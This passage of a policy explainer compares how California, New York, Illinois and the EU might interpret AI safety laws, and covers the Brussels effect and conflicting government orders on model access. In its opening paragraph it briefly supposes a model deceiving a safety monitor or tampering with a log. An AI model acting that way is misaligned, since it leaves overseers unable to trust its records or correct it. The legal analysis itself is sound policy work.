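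Officials can learn more from rival readings of "adequate" or "materially increased" risk. If New York's office treats every successful deception of a monitor as reportable and California's courts don't, officials can later compare what each state found out. They will have to wait for the first public summaries of incidents, which are due in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Having separate interpreters also limits the damage from a bad ruling. If a California judge decided that a model can deceive only in words, and not by tampering with a log, New York could still decide that tampering counts as deception.

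These experiments are less independent than they look. CSIS found that many of the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups worked on the American bills and the EU's Code. They may well have made the same mistakes in both.

### When does the strictest reading become the global one?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide. They do this when the EU market is too big to leave and making a separate product for it would cost too much. CSIS doubts that the effect explains why AI laws look alike, since the laws' drafters influenced each other. The effect could still explain which jurisdiction's interpretation companies follow.

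A lot depends on whether a developer can do something differently in each place:

- **Testing before release** happens once. If one large market reads "adequate" to require 200 hours of outside testing, users everywhere get a model that has had 200 hours.
- **Safeguards for users** can vary by country. A company could monitor accounts more closely in France than in Texas.
- **Internal use** happens where the company works. California has an advantage here because OpenAI and Anthropic would have to move their staff to escape its reading.
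- **The framework itself** is easiest to write once. OpenAI's legal framework covers harmful manipulation, as the EU's Code requires, although California's law doesn't ask for it.

A strict reading also needs an enforcer that companies take seriously, and it can lead companies to withhold products from the jurisdiction. In 2024, Meta decided not to release an image-capable model in the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

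Even the strictest reading of a commitment sometimes can't satisfy every government, because their orders conflict. According to CSIS, the US government blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. If the European Commission demanded access to a model covered by such an order, Anthropic couldn't obey both governments.
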